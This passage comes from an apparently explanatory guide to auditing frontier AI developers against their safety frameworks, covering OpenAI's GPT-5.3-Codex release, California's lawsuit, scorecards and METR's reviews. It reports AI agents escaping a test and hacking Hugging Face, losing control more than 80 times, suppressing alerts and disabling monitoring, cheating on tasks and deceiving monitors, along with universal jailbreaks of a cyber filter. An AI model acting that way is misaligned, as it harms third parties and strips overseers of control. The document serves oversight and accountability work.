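Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, the company still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and its evidence was weak. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes and the judgement of internal experts. Some results in the same document are evidence against its conclusion. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model before release, found that it was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis.

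OpenAI used two standards of proof in one document. It assumed that the model was High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had not seen enough evidence of it. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would probably have had to apply the extra safeguards. None of this proves that the model had the degree of autonomy OpenAI had in mind.

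If instead the Midas Project's interpretation is right, OpenAI's own account makes a breach look likely. The company monitored its staff's use of the model but reviewed the activity only afterwards. It wrote that such monitoring could not prevent harm in the way an adequate report on internal safeguards would require.

Nobody with authority has publicly decided whether OpenAI broke its framework. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, would not confirm or deny an investigation. The answer depends on the meaning of one clause. OpenAI released the model under an interpretation of that clause that it first spelled out on release day, and it supported the interpretation with a measurement it considered weak. An independent reviewer could have asked about the clause before the release, and OpenAI could then have amended the framework openly or added the safeguards. Tyler Johnston,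 the founder of the Midas Project, called the affair "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary.

A similar argument arose in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that one of the models, which OpenAI was using only internally, seemed to meet the framework's criteria for the Critical level. At that level, OpenAI promises sufficient safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release. But the promise has no practical effect until OpenAI itself decides that a model has reached the level.

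### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its safety practices. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His office called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed and exploitable environment without proper oversight.

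IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state claims OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting its AI agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a threat to a considerable number of people. It alleges that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

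The first claim bears directly on statements of compliance. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Bonta contrasting OpenAI's safety promises, which he calls deceptive, with models that "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems monitoring them. To win on this claim, the state will presumably have to identify particular promises and show how they differed from what OpenAI knew or did.

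OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports the company published after the attack, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions. That week OpenAI also announced agreements with four outside evaluators, who will get access to internal models and data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

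The reply leaves much of the factual background undisputed. OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and called the attack a "warning shot". According to the complaint, the company also told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The 80 known incidents Bonta has spoken of are the company's own reports of lost control, and nobody has confirmed them as separate cyberattacks.

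No court has ruled on whether OpenAI misled anyone, broke the law or created a public nuisance. The fact that other developers have the same problem might affect what a court considers reasonable, but it would not make a misleading statement true. The reports OpenAI published after the attack are evidence that it was open from July onwards, but they can't show whether its earlier assurances were accurate.

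The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, although a court could count violations in other ways. The other remedies could matter much more. California wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would also force it to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The case may also make public the internal records that outsiders lacked in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

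### Scoring companies from public documents

Wang and colleagues tried to check 16 companies against the White House commitments using only documents that the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations or has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about three in four, and the whole team discussed the rest.

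The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had joined a year after the first signatories, came last with 13%. The researchers attribute much of the initial disagreement over a quarter of the scores to ambiguous wording. Two honest readers of the same promise and the same documents could therefore often disagree about whether a company had kept it.

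Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights from theft, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators. Together, the 16 companies therefore met at most 10 of a possible 48, or 21%.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies more broadly. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. It also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and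 the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

OpenAI can get 83% from Wang and colleagues and a C on the index because the two measure different things. Wang and colleagues give a company a point on the White House commitments if its documents show that it took a minimal step. The index's reviewers judge the company's practices against an absolute standard, so a company can keep weak promises and still get a poor grade. The index also partly reflects the institute's own views. Its indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement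 that it is safe, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. A developer could do neither and still fully follow its safety framework.

A more basic weakness of both scorecards is that a low score may mean only that a company published little. OpenAI received no credit for an insider threat programme at the end of 2024, but 13 months later it mentioned "Insider-Risk programs" among its security measures in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. The company may have created them in the meantime or had them all along. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, and that some secrecy about security is reasonable.

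A high score, conversely, may mean only that a company wrote the right things down. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. The survey has the same limitation because companies also supply the answers. Neither scorecard could have established which model Google was running in February 2026, or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked when it needed them.

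Scorecards are still useful for finding promises that nobody can evaluate and companies that publish almost nothing. They are easy to repeat, and they give an auditor questions to ask inside the company. But a score of 83% does not mean there is an 83% chance that the company will keep its promises.

### Lapses that companies report themselves

Companies' own reports have also provided some of the best evidence against them. Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls in 2024, and the Midas Project could hardly have made its case against OpenAI without the statements about ambiguous wording, weak tests and incomplete monitoring in the company's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex.

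OpenAI also published poor results for the filter meant to block dangerous cyber requests. In one exercise, outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting past the filter that work on many different requests. They found six that worked on all the sample requests and 14 that worked on most. In a second exercise, testers documented 132 cases in which the filter should have blocked something and didn't. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, it succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests.

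OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable because it had other safeguards behind the filter and could fix the weaknesses the testers had found. Readers who disagree can use the figures to challenge that conclusion, which would be harder if OpenAI had said only that the safeguards met its standard.

California's lawsuit shows that such candour can be used against a developer. Besides the 80 losses of control, Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that they should write less down. Some of OpenAI's disclosures may not have been voluntary, since the attorney general had served it with an investigative subpoena in October. But if companies come to expect openness to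 be punished more heavily than silence, the public will probably learn less from them.

A company can also report only the lapses it was looking for. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its internal monitoring covered all staff use of its Codex models through standard software setups, so misbehaviour in a non-standard setup could have gone unrecorded. For its later model Astra, OpenAI says it has introduced monitoring wherever the model acts as an agent, including in training and evaluation. An auditor could test that claim by staging harmful behaviour in an unusual setup and checking whether an alert reaches the security team.

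## Turning a published framework into criteria that can be checked

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about a clause whose meaning OpenAI explained only on the day it released the model. An auditor can avoid such disputes by writing down what each commitment means, and what would count as breaking it, before examining what the company did.

### Listing the commitments

The auditor first has to establish which version of the framework was in force on the day of each action. Anthropic had six versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force at different times between January and July 2026, and small differences between versions can change the result of an audit. Until July, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance, but from 8 July it had to share them with at least 200 employees. If only 300 people had received an unredacted report, the company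 would probably have broken the earlier rule but met the later one.

The auditor should also save dated copies of the other documents the framework depends on. For Anthropic, these include the Frontier Safety Roadmap and a separate policy on how staff report suspected breaches, which Anthropic revised in February 2026.

The auditor next lists every commitment and sorts each one as checkable, conditional or aspirational. A checkable commitment always applies, and the auditor can use records to check whether the company kept it. A conditional commitment applies only in certain circumstances, so the auditor must also find out whether those circumstances arose. An aspirational statement expresses a hope or a recommendation, so the company cannot breach it. The examples below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026.

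| Statement in the policy | Kind | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Checkable | More than six months between two publication dates |
| Update the board every quarter on staff reports of possible noncompliance | Checkable | A quarter with no update in the board's papers |
| Get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on comparisons with other companies' risks | Conditional | A decision that relies on such a comparison, with no record of approval |
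| Delay a model past the automated-research threshold if no competitor is close behind, until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Conditional | Internal evidence of a clear lead, and continued development without such an argument |
| Promote the recommendations for the whole industry | Aspirational | None |

Whether a statement is binding and whether anyone can measure it are separate questions. Anthropic's goal of outperforming its bug bounty participants is not a hard commitment, but an outsider with access could easily check it against its target date and stated test. Anthropic does commit to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but almost any amount of work could satisfy that commitment.

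A goal can also look binding in one place and optional in another. The policy lists the bug bounty goal in a table under the words "We will", but according to a footnote, this column only summarises commitments made elsewhere. An auditor who read only the table would misclassify the goal.

Some sentences in a framework require nothing of the company. Homewood and colleagues cite an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. The company could comply without consulting anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such lines with conditions that would trigger a consultation. Until a company does this, the auditor should mark the sentence as impossible to breach and leave it out of any count of commitments kept.

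### Three ways to measure compliance

Homewood and colleagues compare three methods. The simplest is to grade each commitment as written, either as pass or fail or on a scale such as compliant, partly compliant and noncompliant. This takes little effort, and readers can easily match the grades to the public text. But this method doesn't clarify vague commitments, which is partly why Wang and colleagues' two scorers disagreed so often.

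A second method translates the framework into controls, which are specific, checkable actions or rules that each have a responsible person and a record. Someone first works out what must be true for a commitment to hold, then identifies or designs controls to make it true. Homewood and colleagues use the example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, which must remain accurate after a model's release. Their five controls are:

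- two staff members with the job of monitoring the safety case
- a procedure for the engineer on call to escalate incidents
- a system for sorting user feedback
- a review every quarter of the ways the model could cause harm
- a meeting about the safety case after each release

The reviewer tests a random selection of controls for each objective. Staff can follow controls more easily than general promises, and when a control fails, the company knows what to fix. Companies can also borrow from established practice in finance and technology. However, controls take effort to design and may become too rigid when the dangers change.

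In this scheme the company, or a firm it hires, designs the controls before the review, so they could be ones the company already passes. In the example, all five controls could be in place and the safety case could still be wrong because the two monitors had missed something. Before testing any of the controls, an auditor should therefore ask whether they would be enough to achieve the objective.

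The third method grades the maturity of the company's processes, usually on five levels. Homewood and colleagues apply it to a commitment to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds. At level one, the company makes few forecasts or none. At level two, it has described its forecasting process and repeats it regularly. At level three, it follows the process consistently and uses the forecasts fully in its decisions. At level four, it tracks their accuracy and brings in outside feedback. At level five, its forecasts consistently match those of the best human forecasters, and a reviewer can reproduce the accuracy figures. The target is often level three.

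Maturity grades suit complex work that a yes-or-no question would oversimplify, and they show a company what to improve next. But they are expensive to set up, and reviewers rarely use them to assess compliance. They can also draw attention to general processes when the company needs to fix one specific problem.

Homewood and colleagues suggest using the framework's unaltered text as criteria for a minimal review, a light set of controls for a more ambitious one, and a comprehensive set for the most thorough. None of these packages includes maturity grades. Leaving them out seems right for most compliance work, because many of a framework's firm promises are actions with dates and responsible people. Maturity grades could still help with forecasting and similar tasks, where doing the work badly is a bigger danger than not doing it. Whichever method auditors use, they should cite the relevant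 clause for each result so that readers can compare it with the public text.

### One clause translated into controls

In version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis of certain models that its staff are using. It must do so within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks that "significantly exceed" those of every model it has already analysed in public. The clause covers risks from misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and from automated research. It is a useful example because it combines an exact deadline with a vague word, "significantly", and because outsiders usually cannot see which models a company uses internally.

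The controls and owners below are illustrative, except for the Responsible Scaling Officer, whom Anthropic makes responsible for implementing its policy.

| Control | Owner | Record | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register each new model when staff start using it | Head of internal deployment | Register of model versions, first day of use and permitted uses | Compare the register with server logs for ten random days | Every model in the logs appears in the register with the correct date |
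| Decide whether the model's risks significantly exceed those already analysed | Responsible Scaling Officer | Signed and dated memo with results and reasons | Read every memo and check its figures against the raw test results | An accurate memo for every registered model within 14 days of first use |
| Publish the analysis on time | Head of policy | Memo and dated copy of the publication | Count the days between the two | No more than 30 days in any case |
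| Cover the risks that made the analysis necessary | Lead author of the analysis | Published analysis and the evidence behind it | Compare the analysis with the memo | The analysis explains how the model changes earlier conclusions about each risk in the memo |

The register and the memo are additions to Anthropic's clause. They are necessary because the 30 days begin only when the company makes its determination, so a company that never made one would never be late. The 14-day limit is also an addition, so if the officer took 20 days, the auditor should report a weak control rather than a breach of the policy.

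Suppose staff at a company with this clause begin using a model on 1 March. The officer signs a memo on 20 March, five days late, finding that the model's risks are significantly greater. The company publishes its analysis on 5 April, 16 days after the memo, which is within the deadline for publication.

Suppose the auditor finds an email from 3 March in which the head of testing told the officer that the model was clearly more dangerous than any the company had analysed. Publication came 33 days after that email. Whether the company broke its promise depends on whether the email counts as a determination, and the clause does not specify who must make one or in what form. If the auditor and the company had agreed beforehand that only a signed memo counts, the company would pass. The auditor should still report the email, because it suggests that the company could extend its deadline by delaying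 the memo.

The meaning of "determination" also matters in practice. Zinner reports that Anthropic used the word in its November 2026 filing about the automated-research threshold, having said in an earlier filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Read literally, this determination did not start the 30 days, because it was about future models and the 30 days depend on a model already in use. An auditor with the register and the memos could check whether such a model existed.

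### Recording a judgement

Applying the word "significantly" will require judgement under any control, but Anthropic has narrowed the room for it a little. It uses the same test to decide which internal models a Risk Report must cover, and there it says that any model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research will qualify. An auditor could reasonably treat every such model as meeting the test in the worked clause.

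For other models, the auditor should write down at least two reasonable interpretations before seeing the results. On a strict interpretation, a model's risks would be significantly greater if it could reliably do a dangerous task that earlier models usually failed. On a looser one, they would be significantly greater only if the model made one of the company's published conclusions about risk untrue. If both interpretations give the same answer, the ambiguity does not affect the finding. If the answers differ, the auditor should report both, say which interpretation is more convincing and why, and recommend clearer wording.

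The record should also include the company's own interpretation and the date it was written. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The date matters because an interpretation the officer wrote before a decision is much better evidence than one written after a complaint.

The word "adequate" can be harder to check, because a clause may let the company decide what counts as adequate. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. An auditor can confirm that they made this decision and should record it under compliance. The decision does not show that the assessment was good, so the auditor should leave that question for the adequacy review.

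Companies can define vague terms more carefully. Anthropic defines a "significantly redacted" Risk Report as one that leaves out so much important information that readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. It also specifies that the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted. The definition still requires judgement, but an auditor can ask each of them what they decided and why.

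METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a good example of how to report an uncertain judgement. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold for automated research. METR reported the two judgements separately, so readers can accept one and reject the other.

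The evidence did not allow a firmer answer about the threshold, which requires the rate of progress to double. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated a doubling, but with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could be well below the threshold or well above it. METR also compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy compares it with progress made without significant help from AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought that the threshold looked as if it had "already been crossed". Anthropic concedes that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". A pass or fail verdict would hide this uncertainty, which is the most useful part of the finding.

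### Ratings of framework quality

A company can pass every control and still have a weak framework. The most detailed published rating of frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research group SaferAI. It scores 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard.

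The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. Risk identification covers known dangers, the search for unknown ones, and how each could lead to harm. Risk analysis covers how much risk the company will accept and the thresholds it uses. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring. Governance covers decision-making, audits, the board and transparency.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
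|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
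| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

These scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, which suggests that companies could close much of the gap without new research. The difference is largest in governance, where the best provisions together would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

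Some of the individual scores matter directly to auditors. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which makes it hard to judge whether a threshold is low enough. All 12 scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. On external audits, G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% because it commits to having one every year, while Anthropic scored 75% and OpenAI 50%.

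The rating does not show that any framework is adequate, because Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality. A company could therefore score well for defining a threshold that was far too high. They acknowledge that judging quality would require internal documents and evidence of how well safeguards work. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Readers should know this, but it does not invalidate the scores, especially as the researchers published their reasons for each one.

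The choice of criteria also affects the ranking. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind here because its framework was more explicit about how its models could cause harm and about monitoring after release. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers companies' wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also graded Google DeepMind higher than Meta.

For an adequacy review, the individual criteria are more useful than the total scores. The auditor can use them to find what a framework leaves out, then ask the company for the reasoning behind its thresholds and safeguards. The auditor must also check which version the researchers scored. Anthropic's score of 34% is for version 2.2 of its framework, from May 2025, which the company has since rewritten.

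### When the promise changes

Under version 2.2, Anthropic could deploy a model only if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the company had put the required safeguards in place and completed a further assessment. According to a footnote, Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this rule with published risk assessments and with promises to delay that apply only in certain competitive situations.

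Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by careful developers could let careless ones set the pace. It said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for, so it separated what it could achieve alone from what the whole industry should do. It also thought fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved "overly rigid".

The old pledge was strict, but it offered less protection in practice because Anthropic had to make a subjective judgement about whether it applied. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for automated research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

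Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that Anthropic's new policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot show that risks are under control. thezvi reproduces his list of complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by listing costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure their risk against one another, their standards could all fall together.

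The critics are right that the promise is weaker. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its competitor conditions apply, so an auditor may rarely be able to show that a delay was required. Anthropic may still be right that stopping unilaterally would do more harm than good, but checking its compliance can't settle that claim, which is about competitors and the world.

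A developer that weakens its commitments may still act cautiously. In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period before using new frontier models to improve later ones, and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls such measures first steps that the company hopes to formalise, but he considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Until the measures become part of the policy, an auditor should report them as voluntary practice, because Anthropic could drop them without breaking a commitment.

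Other changes have been smaller. Anthropic finished evaluations three days late in 2024 and later extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter deadline had led to rushed tests. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. In August 2025, xAI removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft framework from the final version. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI had released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

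Some revisions strengthen a framework. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. An auditor should therefore list every changed commitment as stronger, weaker or merely clearer, with the company's reason and the date. The date matters because an auditor should question a company more closely if it relaxed a rule just before it would have broken that rule than if it did so a year earlier.

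Companies do not always make this comparison easy. Anthropic's changelog has five detailed points on the July 2026 revision, but only two sentences and a link to another page on the much larger February rewrite. The auditor would have to compare the old and new texts clause by clause.

The auditor should also test the company's recent conduct against the previous version of its framework. Suppose the company removed a requirement for certain safeguards, then released a model without them. A fair finding would be: "The company complied with the framework in force. The release would have breached the version that applied until February, which required these safeguards."

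## Testing how the developer identifies risks and responds to them

Once the criteria are written down, the auditor can compare them with what the developer did. It is simplest to follow the developer's own order, examining first the tests it ran on a model and then how it responded to the results.

### Checking the developer's tests

The auditor first needs to check whether the developer tested for every risk listed in its framework. One way is to draw a grid with a row for each risk and a column for each model, and to fill in a square only after seeing the raw test log. The list of models should come from server records, because the company's own list may leave out a model that only its staff used. An empty square is not always a breach, because a framework may let the developer skip a test if the new model is clearly weaker than one it has already tested. In that case, the auditor should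 ask for evidence that the new model is weaker.

The auditor next checks whether the developer tested the version it released. Developers save many versions of a model during training and often keep adjusting it until shortly before release, so the auditor compares the version number in the test log with the one on the servers that customers use. The test settings also matter, because a model that can search the web, run code or spend longer on a problem may succeed at tasks it failed when tested without those options.

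The auditor then looks at how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. In the earlier pathogen test, the model answered 45 of 100 questions and the limit was 60. Suppose the auditor repeats the test, and the model answers 54 when it can reason step by step and 63 when it can also use a search engine. The developer reported its score honestly, but the model was over the limit. If a score is still rising when the testers stop, the auditor should report it as a minimum estimate of the model's ability. The auditor should also ask whether the testers used a version with little safety training, since a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it.

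Finally, the auditor checks that the results were ready before the decision that depended on them, and asks what the company did about any that came in later.

### Confirming a test or using another method

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, distinguishes between confirming a developer's own assessment and "robustness" assessment, which tests the developer's safety claims by other methods. Its report on third-party assessments describes several versions of each.

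| Approach | Method | What the outsider does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Replication | Reruns the developer's test with the same questions and scoring | Needs a nearly identical model and full records of the original test |
| Confirmation | Methodology review | Checks whether the test measures the dangerous ability | Misses mistakes made while running the test |
| Confirmation | Holistic review | Follows the argument from the results to the safety conclusion | Relies on documents, which describe how safeguards should work |
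| Other methods | Open-ended assessment | Tests the model with methods the outsider chose | Quality varies, and few people have the necessary skills |
| Other methods | Adversarial testing | Tries to get past the safeguards as an attacker would | Even expert teams can miss a method of attack |

In the pathogen example, replication could show that the score of 45 was correct. A methodology review could find that the questions test only textbook knowledge. Measuring how much the model helps a novice in a laboratory would require a different test, perhaps one that gives inexperienced volunteers a harmless laboratory task and compares those who have the model with those who don't.

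The forum also describes a third use of outsiders: supplying expertise or extra staff for the developer's own tests. This can improve the tests, but an auditor should count it as part of the developer's work, not as a check on that work.

The forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far below the capability thresholds, and that models near or above them might also benefit from independent methods. This would save scarce experts for the cases that matter most. However, developers usually judge a model's distance from a threshold using their own tests, which may be unreliable. A short independent test of every model would reduce this problem with modest effort.

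### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has used both approaches at Anthropic. Its review of the company's February 2026 Risk Report was mainly confirmation. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative.

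For its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR received the survey questions, a non-public document with further evidence, and answers to its own questions. It picked out Anthropic's main claims and graded each on how clearly the company presented the evidence, how well the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed.

The survey had a serious flaw in its answer options. It asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers entirely, for example by running all the experiments while people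 chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Grading the conclusion and the evidence separately is useful here, because a developer that reaches the right answer by a weak method could easily be wrong about its next model.

METR's later work on the August 2026 Risk Report varied widely in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who work only from a report can find gaps in its argument but can't check whether test logs contradict it.

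The November review of the section on automated research went much further, because METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Anthropic co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer Sam McCandlish said the company had provided test scores for unreleased models, estimates of their progress and interviews with researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

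METR compared the scores of successive models on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the reason. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

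In informal polls and interviews, employees using the most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Both figures could be true, since a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. But METR had warned in its earlier review that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work, so the test scores are probably the better evidence.

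Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they have to trust its judgement. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

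METR's review was also late. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that the August report covered events only up to 15 July. METR published its review 16 weeks later, on 5 November, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more internal models. An auditor who wants to influence a decision has to start before the company writes its report.

### Checking the response

If a test shows that a safeguard is required, the auditor needs to find out when the company switched it on. An announcement is weak evidence of this. The history of changes to the company's systems and daily counts of blocked requests are better evidence. If a filter blocked hundreds of requests a day in March and none in April, either users abruptly changed their behaviour or the filter stopped working.

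Companies can miss such failures themselves. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter. The company then raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". Anthropic could therefore have told an auditor in good faith that the safeguard was in place when it was not.

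A filter may also run without being effective. The auditor can test it with requests that look dangerous but would do no harm if answered, and bring in skilled attackers for the harder cases. The test should cover every route by which customers reach the model, because a company may protect its chat website but forget a programming interface that business customers use.

The auditor should next check who approved the release, whether the framework authorized that person to do so, and what they had read before signing. An approval means little if the officer signed before the test results arrived or saw only a summary that left out the worst ones.

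Disagreement is harder to trace because people often express it in conversation. The auditor can read comments on drafts, look for tests that staff proposed and managers cancelled, and interview employees the company did not choose, including some who have left. Each serious objection should have a reply from someone with authority, dated before the decision. The company may reject an objection, but it should be able to show why it did.

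Anthropic's employee survey shows why this matters. Five of the 16 respondents initially chose an answer that implied a higher chance that the model could replace a researcher. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of them had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) counted this as a significant issue in its original review but dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

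METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five respondents it contacted, but METR saw only summaries of the conversations. Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody pressures them, because nobody asks the other respondents whether they were too optimistic. An auditor could avoid this by interviewing some people who gave worrying answers and some who didn't.

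### How many cases to check

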